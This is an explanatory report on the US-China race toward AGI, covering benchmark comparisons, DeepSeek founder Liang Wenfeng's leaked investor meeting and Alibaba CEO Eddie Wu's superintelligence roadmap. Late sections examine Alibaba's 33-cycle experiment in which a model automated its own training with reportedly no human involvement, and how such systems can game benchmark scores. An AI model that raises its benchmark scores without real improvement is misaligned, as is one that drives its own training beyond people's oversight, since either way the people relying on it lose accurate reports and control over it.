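# The US-China race to AGI: what DeepSeek, Alibaba and the US laboratories aim for, and who leads

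## The companies, the terms and the course of the race since 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Companies in the United States and China say they are building it, and since about 2023 politicians, investors and journalists have described the effort as a race between the two countries. The companies define AGI differently, and there is no agreed test for deciding who has won. Outsiders can watch the new models that a dozen or so companies release, and most of the argument about who is ahead is over how to compare them.

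### The terms

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Executives often switch between the two terms in the same speech, so it helps to note which one they used.

Nearly all the systems in the race are large language models. These models learn from vast amounts of text, computer code and images, and store what they learn in their parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. In the second, called post-training, the developer shapes it for particular work, often by setting it problems and rewarding correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. A developer can also post-train an existing model further and release the result under a new name.

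Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It depends on the number and speed of the chips and how long they run. More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, which is why the US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions also cover the machines that make such chips (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S*). The number of parameters is a much poorer guide to quality. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it reported that the model, with 552 billion parameters, outperformed its V4-Pro, which has about three times as many.

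A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Models lose this status quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with enough computers can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed (or proprietary) model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. A company cannot take back weights it has published. Open-weight models are usually not fully open, since developers seldom publish the training data. For much of this period, "Chinese" and "open-weight" described nearly the same models, and people often use the terms interchangeably, but Alibaba did not publish the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to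 US Rivals* (2026).

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. FrontierCode 2.0, one of nine benchmarks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines into its Intelligence Index, has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. The score depends on whether the person who maintains the project would accept the model's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Cognition, the company behind the test, keeps the tasks private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill. Scores also depend on the effort setting that many models have, which controls how much work they do before they answer. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its index at low effort and at 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. A single score for a model is therefore its score at one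 setting, usually the most expensive one.

### The companies

On the American side, OpenAI makes the GPT models and began the present boom with its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave away the weights of its Llama models for years and now competes with the newer Muse family. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the US frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

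China has more companies in the race, and their origins are more unusual. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that traded by algorithm. It describes itself as a research company "focused on building world-leading general artificial intelligence". Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models and has also declared AGI its goal. It owns the *South China Morning Post*, which covers the race closely and has a potential conflict of interest when it reports on Qwen. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu in China, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters in July, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has had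 its greatest impact in AI abroad with Seedance, which generates video.

Besides these six, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi all maintain model families, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026. Gul regards the large number of companies as a national strength, since China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of them failed badly. But every company that trains its own large model needs a share of the country's chips, and US export controls have made the best ones scarce.

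Judging by how they describe themselves, DeepSeek and Alibaba don't fit well with the common view, which Gul also repeats, that Americans are aiming for AGI while China cares more about practical uses. That view may hold for the two economies as a whole.

### From GPT-4 to November 2026

The United States began with a large lead. Washington introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that set the standard for the rest of that year. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts then put the American lead at three years or more. Chinese developers responded with what Chow calls "fast following", adopting methods that others had shown to work and looking for cheaper ways to implement them.

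DeepSeek-R1 made the strategy famous. Released on 20 January 2025, R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind only the previous September. R1 matched it on several mathematics and coding benchmarks, and DeepSeek published the weights and described the training method. A week later, on Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's phone app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and share prices fell sharply. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17 percent of its value, close to $600 billion, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company. Gul puts the total loss for US technology stocks at $1 trillion.

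DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million in rented chip time. Investors who sold reasoned roughly that if a few million dollars could buy a model near the frontier, American companies were perhaps spending far too much on chips, which made Nvidia's future sales doubtful. But the figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek itself had pointed out, so it understated the cost of catching up. Cheaper AI can also increase the demand for chips, because people find more uses for it. American companies went on to buy more chips, and Nvidia's share price had recovered by the summer. The sell-off is better evidence of what investors had assumed about China than of how good R1 was.

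By the spring of 2026 Chinese companies made the best open-weight models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April, within days of new models from Moonshot and Xiaomi. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked these three above all other open-weight models, with DeepSeek's slightly behind the other two, and placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first overall. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index with harder tests, so its April and November scores are on different scales. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. According to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026), it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

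Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in mid-July and caused the biggest stir since R1. In its announcement, *Kimi-K3* (2026), Moonshot AI described the model as the first open one in the three-trillion-parameter class and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reflected the mood that week. The article based this claim on two of the rankings run by Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and on K3's price, which was 40 percent below that of a leading US model. Further down, it noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 and might restore some of the US lead.

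They did so within about three months. In the ranking that Artificial Analysis published on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took the first two places, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI filled the top five. Meta had released Muse Wonder earlier that month, and Google was releasing its Gemini 4 models one after another. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google released Gemini 4 Neon.

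Chinese companies also kept releasing models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training, on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. DeepSeek had begun retiring V4-Pro in September in favour of the smaller V4.1-Flash, and a larger V4.1-Pro was still to come.

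At the start of December 2026, the strongest models American companies have released are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind those two. The strongest Chinese model on the same index is Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. Qwen4-Max has 43, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32 in late October.

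Arena's voters rank the models differently. They choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The highest-ranked Chinese model was Kimi K3, from July, seven places above its successor.

### Four meanings of "leading"

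A perfect ranking of these models would answer the question of who leads in only one sense. People who say that a country leads in AI may mean that it has the best released model, the best model including unreleased ones, the most computing power, or the most users. A country can be first in one of these and second in another, so the answer depends on which is meant.

Most headlines are about the best released model, because anyone can test it. Customers choosing a product today also need to know which model that is. The weakness of this meaning of "leading" is that the best model depends on the task. No model came first on all nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' October index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of them, a test of command-line work.

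A company's best model, however, is often unavailable to the public. Developers test a new model before releasing it, sometimes for months, and may decide not to release it at all. Meanwhile, their staff can use it, including to develop the next one. Leading laboratories are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI does the research that produces a better one. If that works, AGI would exist inside a company before anyone outside could measure it. Public comparisons also make a developer that releases each model as soon as it is ready look closer to a more cautious rival than it is. Outsiders know little about unreleased models beyond what the companies choose to disclose.

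People who care about the next few years tend to watch computing power most closely, even though a company with a great many chips can still make mediocre models. Computing power limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of the finished model can work at once. Governments can also act on it most easily, because chips, unlike ideas for better training methods, are physical objects that cross borders.

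Adoption, or how widely a model is used, can depend more on price and convenience than on the last few points on a benchmark. Analysts measure it by users, downloads, revenue or tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by Gul's figures. Xiaomi's best model was still some way short of the frontier at the time. Axios's July article likewise concluded that America might keep pushing the frontier forward and still be unable to stop other countries from choosing something cheaper.

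## What DeepSeek says it is building

DeepSeek publishes its models and papers describing them, but it rarely talks about its plans. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has given very few interviews. The fullest account of his aims comes from a May 2026 meeting that he meant to keep private, where he spent almost four hours explaining DeepSeek to investors in its first outside funding round. A transcript spread across the Chinese internet in late July.

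### How far to trust the transcript

The transcript is a 42-page PDF, and nobody has said publicly who made it. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, quotes a note in which the compiler dates the recording to 20 May and explains that speech-recognition software transcribed the audio and an AI model then tidied the text. The software did not separate the speakers, and the compiler warns that names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 looked for the recording but could not find it.

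The contents are less well attested than the number of reports suggests. One of the earliest reports, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), came from a Chinese media account that had collected 52 remarks from various sources and reworded some of them. The technology site IT Home summarised that article, and 金融界's *梁文锋4小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reprinted the summary. Li's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) drew on IT Home for an English version. Because the other three reports derive from the first, the four together are about as strong as evidence as one report.

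The best check is *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), published in National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. Its reporters obtained the record, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions, and it had not officially confirmed the document when Feng (2026) wrote about it a few days later in *Low profile, high AI ambition*. The company has reasons to stay quiet. The host asked the investors not to pass on figures such as the number of chips, and in the record Liang says that DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips.

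Other reporting supports the gist of the leaked document. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation. After the leak, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company was pausing its fundraising, which it would be unlikely to do if it knew the document was invented.

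The details are less reliable, because some names are garbled in the published copies. Liang describes a model that DeepSeek priced high and then cut to a quarter of that price. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) calls the model "DDCP". 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) calls it "DCP" and explains this as a technical term for a way of running models. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) has DeepSeek V4, which is more plausible. Elsewhere, transcription software apparently rendered the names of Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models as "Office" and "MIS".

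The published versions agree that Liang puts AGI before profit. They also agree on the order of his technical roadmap, what DeepSeek will leave to others and how it sets prices. Accounts differ on how far behind the United States he thinks DeepSeek is and what the company was worth when the investors bought their stakes.

### The staircase to AGI

The fullest published text of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour meeting with investors is *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek's goal is AGI and that everything it sells is a by-product. When millions of people suddenly started using its chatbot in early 2025, the company had no plan for them, and for a time it did not want to keep the service going. Liang compares such opportunities to sesame seeds and a larger one ahead to a watermelon. He says DeepSeek will pursue the smaller ones if they take few resources.

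He calls this restraint and defends it as strategy, arguing that a company that takes on less is more likely to succeed at what matters. He also argues that AGI will be so valuable that there is no point worrying now about how large a share to take.

Liang doesn't offer a test for AGI. He says people define it differently, but that this need not stop anyone from aiming at it. Late in the meeting, he gives a more definite answer to an investor's question. As long as AI has no body, he wants AGI to help build the next version of the model, and once AI has a body, he wants it to build the next robot.

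Liang describes progress as a staircase on which each step rests on the one below. Language models came first, followed in 2025 by chain-of-thought, the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1. The step for 2026 is agents, which carry out a task over many actions, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Each step also has a limit. Liang thinks chain-of-thought made models better than the best people at olympiad mathematics but did not produce AGI, and he expects agents to fall short of it too.

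The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training has ended. Liang argues that present-day models already do better than people when given a clear problem with all the relevant context. But a new employee who has spent two months getting to know a company can act on an instruction as short as "ask Xiao Wang to come over", while a model needs to be told who Wang is, what his job is and where to find him. Nobody can write down everything a colleague knows, so AI cannot yet replace the colleague. Liang would not call a model "next generation" unless it could learn in this way.

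After that he expects recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps with the research on the next. He first calls its starting point a singularity but then withdraws the word. He expects a long, gradual change that speeds up but has no threshold. Robots come last. He includes them because people want help with housework and with looking after their elderly parents, which a computer cannot give. He puts them last partly because self-improving AI, if it arrives first, can do most of the work on robotics.

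This roadmap is clearer about the order of the problems than about their solutions. When an investor asked how soon continual learning might arrive, Liang gave no date. He said that nobody in the world has found a method that works well, and that DeepSeek has some promising ideas but none that works yet. DeepSeek staff call this kind of research a lucky dip. It needs few chips and no project team, anyone may try, and nobody can predict who will find something. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, credits Liang with honesty on this point and notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of discussion.

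In line with its roadmap, DeepSeek is working on coding agents before agents for finance or medicine, because an agent that can program can also do many other things and because DeepSeek can use coding agents itself. Liang says a new model should first be useful to the company's own researchers, which he considers the fastest way to AGI.

He thinks video and 3D generation are good businesses but don't raise the ceiling of intelligence, so DeepSeek will not pursue them. For now, he says the same of world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Products need the ability to handle images and sound, and he promised it for later versions of V4.

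### Open models and ten-month prices

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's strongest models will probably stay open, and that the company runs the same models it gives away. One of his reasons for keeping them open is morale. DeepSeek has no performance targets and, by his account, hardly any organisation, so a shared belief in making AI useful to everyone holds its staff together. Openness was part of that belief from the start. He thinks Z.ai, by contrast, publishes its weights reluctantly.

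Liang's commercial argument depends on DeepSeek's API prices, the rates it charges other companies to use its models in their software. DeepSeek aims for a price at which new machines earn back their cost in about ten months, which Liang equates with a sixfold profit. The machines would earn back their cost six times if they lasted five years, the life he assumes for Nvidia's chips. But the first ten months' earnings only repay the hardware, and the sixfold figure also leaves out research costs.

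The ratio resembles one that DeepSeek published in 2025. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) recounts the company's estimate that one day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 if it had charged R1's prices for everything, against $87,072 for renting the chips. Its real income was much lower, because the app was free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and customers got a discount at night.

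At that margin, Liang says, releasing the weights does not hurt DeepSeek. Another company can download the model and sell access to it, but it cannot undercut DeepSeek because its running costs are higher. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a rival willing to accept twentyfold would take its customers. He admits that DeepSeek could earn more by charging more, since customers would use nearly as many tokens if the price doubled.

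DeepSeek's openness depends on its ability to run its models more cheaply than its rivals can. Liang believes Alibaba or Tencent would pay several times as much to run the same models. If one of them learned to run them just as cheaply, the argument for giving the models away would be weaker, leaving only a belief in openness as a reason to do it.

Liang also argues more broadly that greed is a disadvantage. He expects a company that hopes to take 5 percent of the world's economic output to lose to one that would settle for 1 percent, which would in turn lose to one that would settle for less. He names OpenAI as a company heading for this problem. His argument assumes, as he believes, that rivals will end up with products that differ little except in cost, timing and convenience.

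### His estimate of the gap

Asked about the shortage of computing power, Liang gave several estimates of DeepSeek's lag: 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, "two years" and finally "one to two years". 凤凰网科技 used 12 to 18 months in its summary, which is a fair reading of his answer. He was estimating as he spoke, and he named no test or pair of models. CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, has since tested V4 directly.

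Liang says DeepSeek manages this with a twentieth of America's computing power, though he does not make clear whether he means one American laboratory or several. He would like to cut the American advantage from twenty times to a few times, and the delay to six months or even three. He thinks DeepSeek could then overtake the Americans in a few chosen areas, but not in every area while they have at least ten times its computing power.

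Liang says DeepSeek has about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably meaning the computing power of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Most of this capacity had arrived in the month or two before the meeting. The shortage of chips limits the size of its models. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number of active parameters largely determines the cost of training and running the model. Liang believes that the largest American model has about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese models have tens of billions. American companies do not publish such numbers, so his figure for the American model is a competitor's guess. He would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 200,000 of Huawei's, to train a model of that size, with nothing left over for experiments.

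He thinks talent explains almost nothing. The researchers on both sides are often Chinese, and whether a clever graduate emigrates or stays is more or less chance. Those who stay learn more slowly because they have fewer chips to experiment with, so he attributes even the difference in skill to computing power.

Later in the meeting, however, Liang tells an investor who asks about post-training that DeepSeek is behind mainly in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that experts have written or marked for a model to learn from. American laboratories started earlier. He says the bottleneck in this area is time, and that neither money nor chips would remove it. About half of DeepSeek's most important researchers were labelling data.

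Liang also complains that China has too many companies building large models, which spreads its chips thinly, and he expects three or four to survive. Gul, by contrast, counted the number of Chinese laboratories as a national strength. If Liang is right, China's chip shortage is partly due to how it divides the chips it has.

Liang hopes to catch up, but he also expects AI to speed up AI research. If it does, a company with more chips and a better model should pull further ahead each year. A follower can still learn from what the leader publishes or sells, and better algorithms can save a lot of computing power. But Liang never explains why the lag should shrink while AI is speeding up research.

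### AGI was the aim from the start

DeepSeek was already discussing AGI in May 2023, although some coverage of the leak gave the impression that it had turned towards AGI recently. When Liang's hedge fund High-Flyer named its new AI company that month, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that DeepSeek would work on real human-level AI and wanted to investigate AGI as well as reproduce ChatGPT. Liang said the fund had collected some 10,000 advanced chips mainly because he was curious.

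In July 2024 the same publication asked him why DeepSeek was redesigning models instead of building applications. He answered that the goal was AGI, according to 姚, who compares both interviews with the leaked text. He was already defending open source then. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him calling it "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice".

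DeepSeek's roadmap has changed because agents and self-improving AI are much closer than they were in 2023. The larger change is in how Liang Wenfeng talks about money. 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切* recalls his earlier rule against outside financing, a stock market listing and commercialisation. In May 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek had always been commercial but had never made that its goal.

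### What DeepSeek has done

DeepSeek's research record fits what it says fairly well. According to ChinaTalk, it has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell them. Some of its technical work has come from the free exploration that Liang praises. In the 2024 interview, he said that multi-head latent attention, a method that cuts the memory a model needs to generate text, began with one young researcher's personal interest. The company then formed a team that spent months making it work.

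DeepSeek's motives are harder to infer from its recent models. Liang told the investors that V4 was still rather rough, that he liked to release a version every two or three months and that the next might come at the end of June. V4.1-Flash came out only in September. It is a small model that beats its larger predecessor, which is the sort of efficiency Liang says he wants. But he also says that he believes in scale and that DeepSeek makes its models as large as its chips allow. A company devoted to efficiency would release much the same models as a company short of chips, so we cannot tell from V4.1-Flash whether DeepSeek is driven more by a commitment to efficiency or by a shortage of chips.

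Liang says the stability of the team is the only interest DeepSeek cannot compromise on, and that the company is certain to reach AGI as long as nobody leaves. Staff seldom work overtime, and he tries to limit assigned work to half of their time so they can spend the rest on research they choose. This is hard to reconcile with half of the core researchers currently labelling data. Liang also said he was already introducing departments, some with a strict hierarchy, because the company had grown too large to get things done without them.

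DeepSeek's finances have changed most. In March 2025 Liang was still turning investors away, according to Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. By June 2026 the company had raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The newsletter Sinocism (2026), which translated one Chinese account, lists 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital, and 1 billion from a national AI fund. Alibaba, which TMTPost had expected in May to be a lead investor, is not on the list.

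Sources disagree about DeepSeek's valuation. Sinocism reports about $54.3 billion before the new funding, while 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reports $52 billion after it. Measured on the same basis, the two figures differ by roughly $10 billion.

Liang told the investors he would use the money for share options, to keep his staff from leaving, and spend the rest on chips as fast as he could buy them at a reasonable price. He said it would be ideal to spend all of it within six months, but he doubted that anyone would sell him that many chips.

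### Whether investors will change the aim

For now the investors have little power to change anything. According to 字母榜, only the national AI fund bought shares directly and received votes. Tencent, CATL and the others invested through a partnership that Liang controls, and he still owns about 78 percent of the company. They accepted these terms because they were competing to invest. One well-known firm had one day to prove it had the money for a 2 billion yuan stake and dropped out, according to 金融界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026).

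DeepSeek's backers also have less reason to push for quick profits than one might expect. Liang told them that annual revenue from business customers could reach several hundred million dollars if demand kept growing and he could get more chips. If revenue reached $500 million, a $52 billion valuation would be about a hundred times that. The price makes sense only if DeepSeek becomes much more than a cheap API service, so its backers have a stake in the AGI plan too.

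A stock market listing would bring different pressures. In June the Shanghai exchange opened its technology board to developers of large AI models that have little revenue so far. Applicants must disclose user numbers and how heavily customers use their models, and they need a place in well-known model rankings, all things Liang says he does not chase.

In July, *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was preparing to list and seeking more money at a much higher valuation. ChinaTalk relays reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he stopped the new funding round and put off the listing. The delay seems to have been short. By mid-September DeepSeek had engaged CITIC Securities for a possible Shanghai listing and planned to hire the venture capitalist Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek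 hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026).

Listing would also serve Liang's own purposes by letting employees sell the shares meant to retain them and by helping to pay for more chips. When an investor asked how he would balance research against public shareholders, he said he wanted both and thought he could have both. Revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs. If AI stopped improving altogether, the company could focus entirely on selling API access, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company.

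That answer suggests that several years without progress on continual learning could change DeepSeek's aim, because Liang has already told his investors what the company would do instead. Impatient investors are less likely to change it. Liang has most of the shares and nearly all the votes, so he can ignore them for years.

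## What Alibaba says it is building

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), announces his aims on earnings calls and at conferences, whereas Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's in private. There is little doubt about what Wu said, but it is harder to judge how seriously to take it, because he also runs Alibaba Cloud, which rents out the computers that AI runs on.

In a 2024 speech, Wu said the industry was still in "the early stages of the AGI transformation" (Alibaba Cloud, 2024). Two years later he was aiming for superintelligence and predicting that machines would do nearly all the world's thinking.

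### AGI as the primary goal, February 2025

On 20 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba reported its quarterly results. In his prepared remarks (Alibaba, 2025), Wu promised that the company would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years than in the past ten, but he did not mention AGI. He brought it up when a Citigroup analyst asked how the spending would affect profits. In StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Wu says through an interpreter that Alibaba's "first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI".

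Wu gave two reasons. First, people had found uses for AI in writing and search because models had become more capable, so he expected still more capable models to create more uses. Second, he said AGI could influence or even replace about half of the world's economic output, the share he attributed to pay for mental and physical work. He defined AGI as AI that can replace or achieve 80 percent of human capabilities. Half is a high estimate under that definition, since AI that fell 20 percent short of people would presumably leave them some of the wages.

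A JPMorgan analyst then asked about DeepSeek and whether, if good models were free, the money would now be in computing power. Wu replied that the differences between models were narrowing, and that open and closed models were both good for Alibaba because they all had to run on a cloud. He said renting out that cloud was the clearest way to make money from AI, and compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid.

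### Superintelligence, September 2025

Wu raised the goal on 24 September 2025 at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. In Geopolitechs' English text of the speech, *Alibaba CEO*, he says that AGI now seems inevitable and is only a beginning. He says AGI would free people from 80 percent of routine work, and superintelligence would solve problems that people cannot, in medicine, energy and interstellar travel. ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

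Wu described three stages on the way there:

- **Learning from people.** Models absorb the text that people have put online and learn to converse and reason.
- **Assisting people.** Models use tools and carry out tasks. Wu placed the world in this stage, and said that better coding was the key to longer and harder tasks.
- **Surpassing people.** Models improve themselves.

Wu thinks the last stage requires raw data from the physical world and self-learning. A car company's boss plans next year's car from surveys and meetings, and an AI that sees only the surveys has the same limits. Wu thinks an AI with all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. With self-learning, models would build their own training systems, redesign their own architecture and keep adjusting their parameters as they work. Wu thus combines what Liang treats as two separate steps, continual learning and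 recursive self-improvement.

In September, Wu said the world was already in the second of his three stages. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, he named the stages as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Either Wu thought AGI had already arrived or he had changed the stages, and his 80 percent definition is too vague to tell which.

The rest of Wu's Apsara speech was about business. He said there may be only five or six cloud platforms in the world big enough to meet future demand for computing from AI models and agents, and suggested that each person might one day have the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI, working for them. He put February's pledge at 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years and said Alibaba would add to it. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in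 2032 as in 2022.

### A thousand times human thinking, September 2026

At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3 percent as much thinking as humanity, and forecast that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much as humans. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) also reports his prediction that machines will do 99.9 percent of cognitive work, the same forecast expressed as a share. He said machines already do 99.9 percent of physical work.

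The forecast implies more than 30,000-fold growth, but Wu gave no date for it and thinking has no agreed unit, so it is better understood as an analogy with electricity. 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型* (2026) recounts his example of Edison's Pearl Street power station, which opened in 1882 mainly to replace oil lamps and candles. Washing machines and air conditioners came later. Wu thinks that AI coding, like the electric light, replaces something people could already do, and that nobody has yet invented the products that will define the new era.

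Alibaba still aimed to build superintelligence and now had more specific plans for reaching it. LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release, lists Qwen 4, then in training, followed by Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, which would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, roughly two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship at the time.

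Qwen4-Max came out eight weeks later with 2.4 trillion parameters, no more than its predecessor. It uses 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Both figures fit Liang's remark that Chinese models have tens of billions of active parameters. Alibaba has not yet shown that it can train a model as large as the one it has planned.

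Wu also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. For comparison, ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) puts the AI computing capacity of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, at about 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, with a goal of more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If SpaceX meets that goal, it will reach half of Alibaba's target about five years before Alibaba's deadline. Alibaba's figure also covers its whole cloud business, including work unrelated to AI. According to Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026), Wu admitted that worldwide shortages of data-centre equipment were already slowing the company down.

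### The 33-cycle experiment

Alibaba also reported that it had begun work on self-improvement, the last of Wu's stages. For more than a month, Qwen3.8-Max ran a project to improve its own training. It completed 33 cycles of designing the training process, producing and checking the training data, planning experiments and diagnosing what had gone wrong. The updated model scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 40.

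The press release calls the runs "fully automated". 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, says people had "zero" involvement, though somebody must have chosen the goal and supplied the chips. 李 also counts 33 "effective" cycles, so there may have been others that didn't work. Both accounts attribute the five points to self-improvement together with other techniques, including post-training, so we do not know how much the automated work contributed.

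Alibaba did not publish the score after each cycle, the computing power used, or a comparison with what its own engineers could have achieved in the same month. It also did not say whether each improved model ran the next cycle. If the original model ran all 33 cycles, this was automated tuning, which is useful but not recursive. In a recursive process, later cycles might gain more than earlier ones, or at least keep producing gains, but the two published scores are not enough to tell whether this happened.

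The choice of test is another weakness, because the Artificial Analysis index averages a known set of benchmarks. A system that finds a model's weak points and makes training data to fix them can raise the model's score on those benchmarks without improving it much elsewhere. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of its private tests to 40 percent of the total on 4 September because it was worried about such gaming. Developers could still prepare for the other 60 percent in this way, and could practise the type of task in a private test without seeing the questions.

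A model can also score higher by working longer. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reported that the original Qwen3.8-Max made a large gain on one test of office work while taking 64 steps per task, compared with its predecessor's 14. That model also scored 56 on the August version of the index, ten points above its predecessor. A five-point gain is therefore well within what Alibaba achieves by ordinary means, although the two versions of the index have different scales.

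The improved model is probably the version dated 2 September, a month after the original went on sale. If so, Alibaba finished it two days before Artificial Analysis added new tests to its index. Some of the model's gains may then have come from tests that were not in the index during its training, which would count in Alibaba's favour. In September 李 placed the model in the same tier as the best Claude and GPT models. But at the start of December, on a harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gave it 34 points, against a median of 44 for comparable models.

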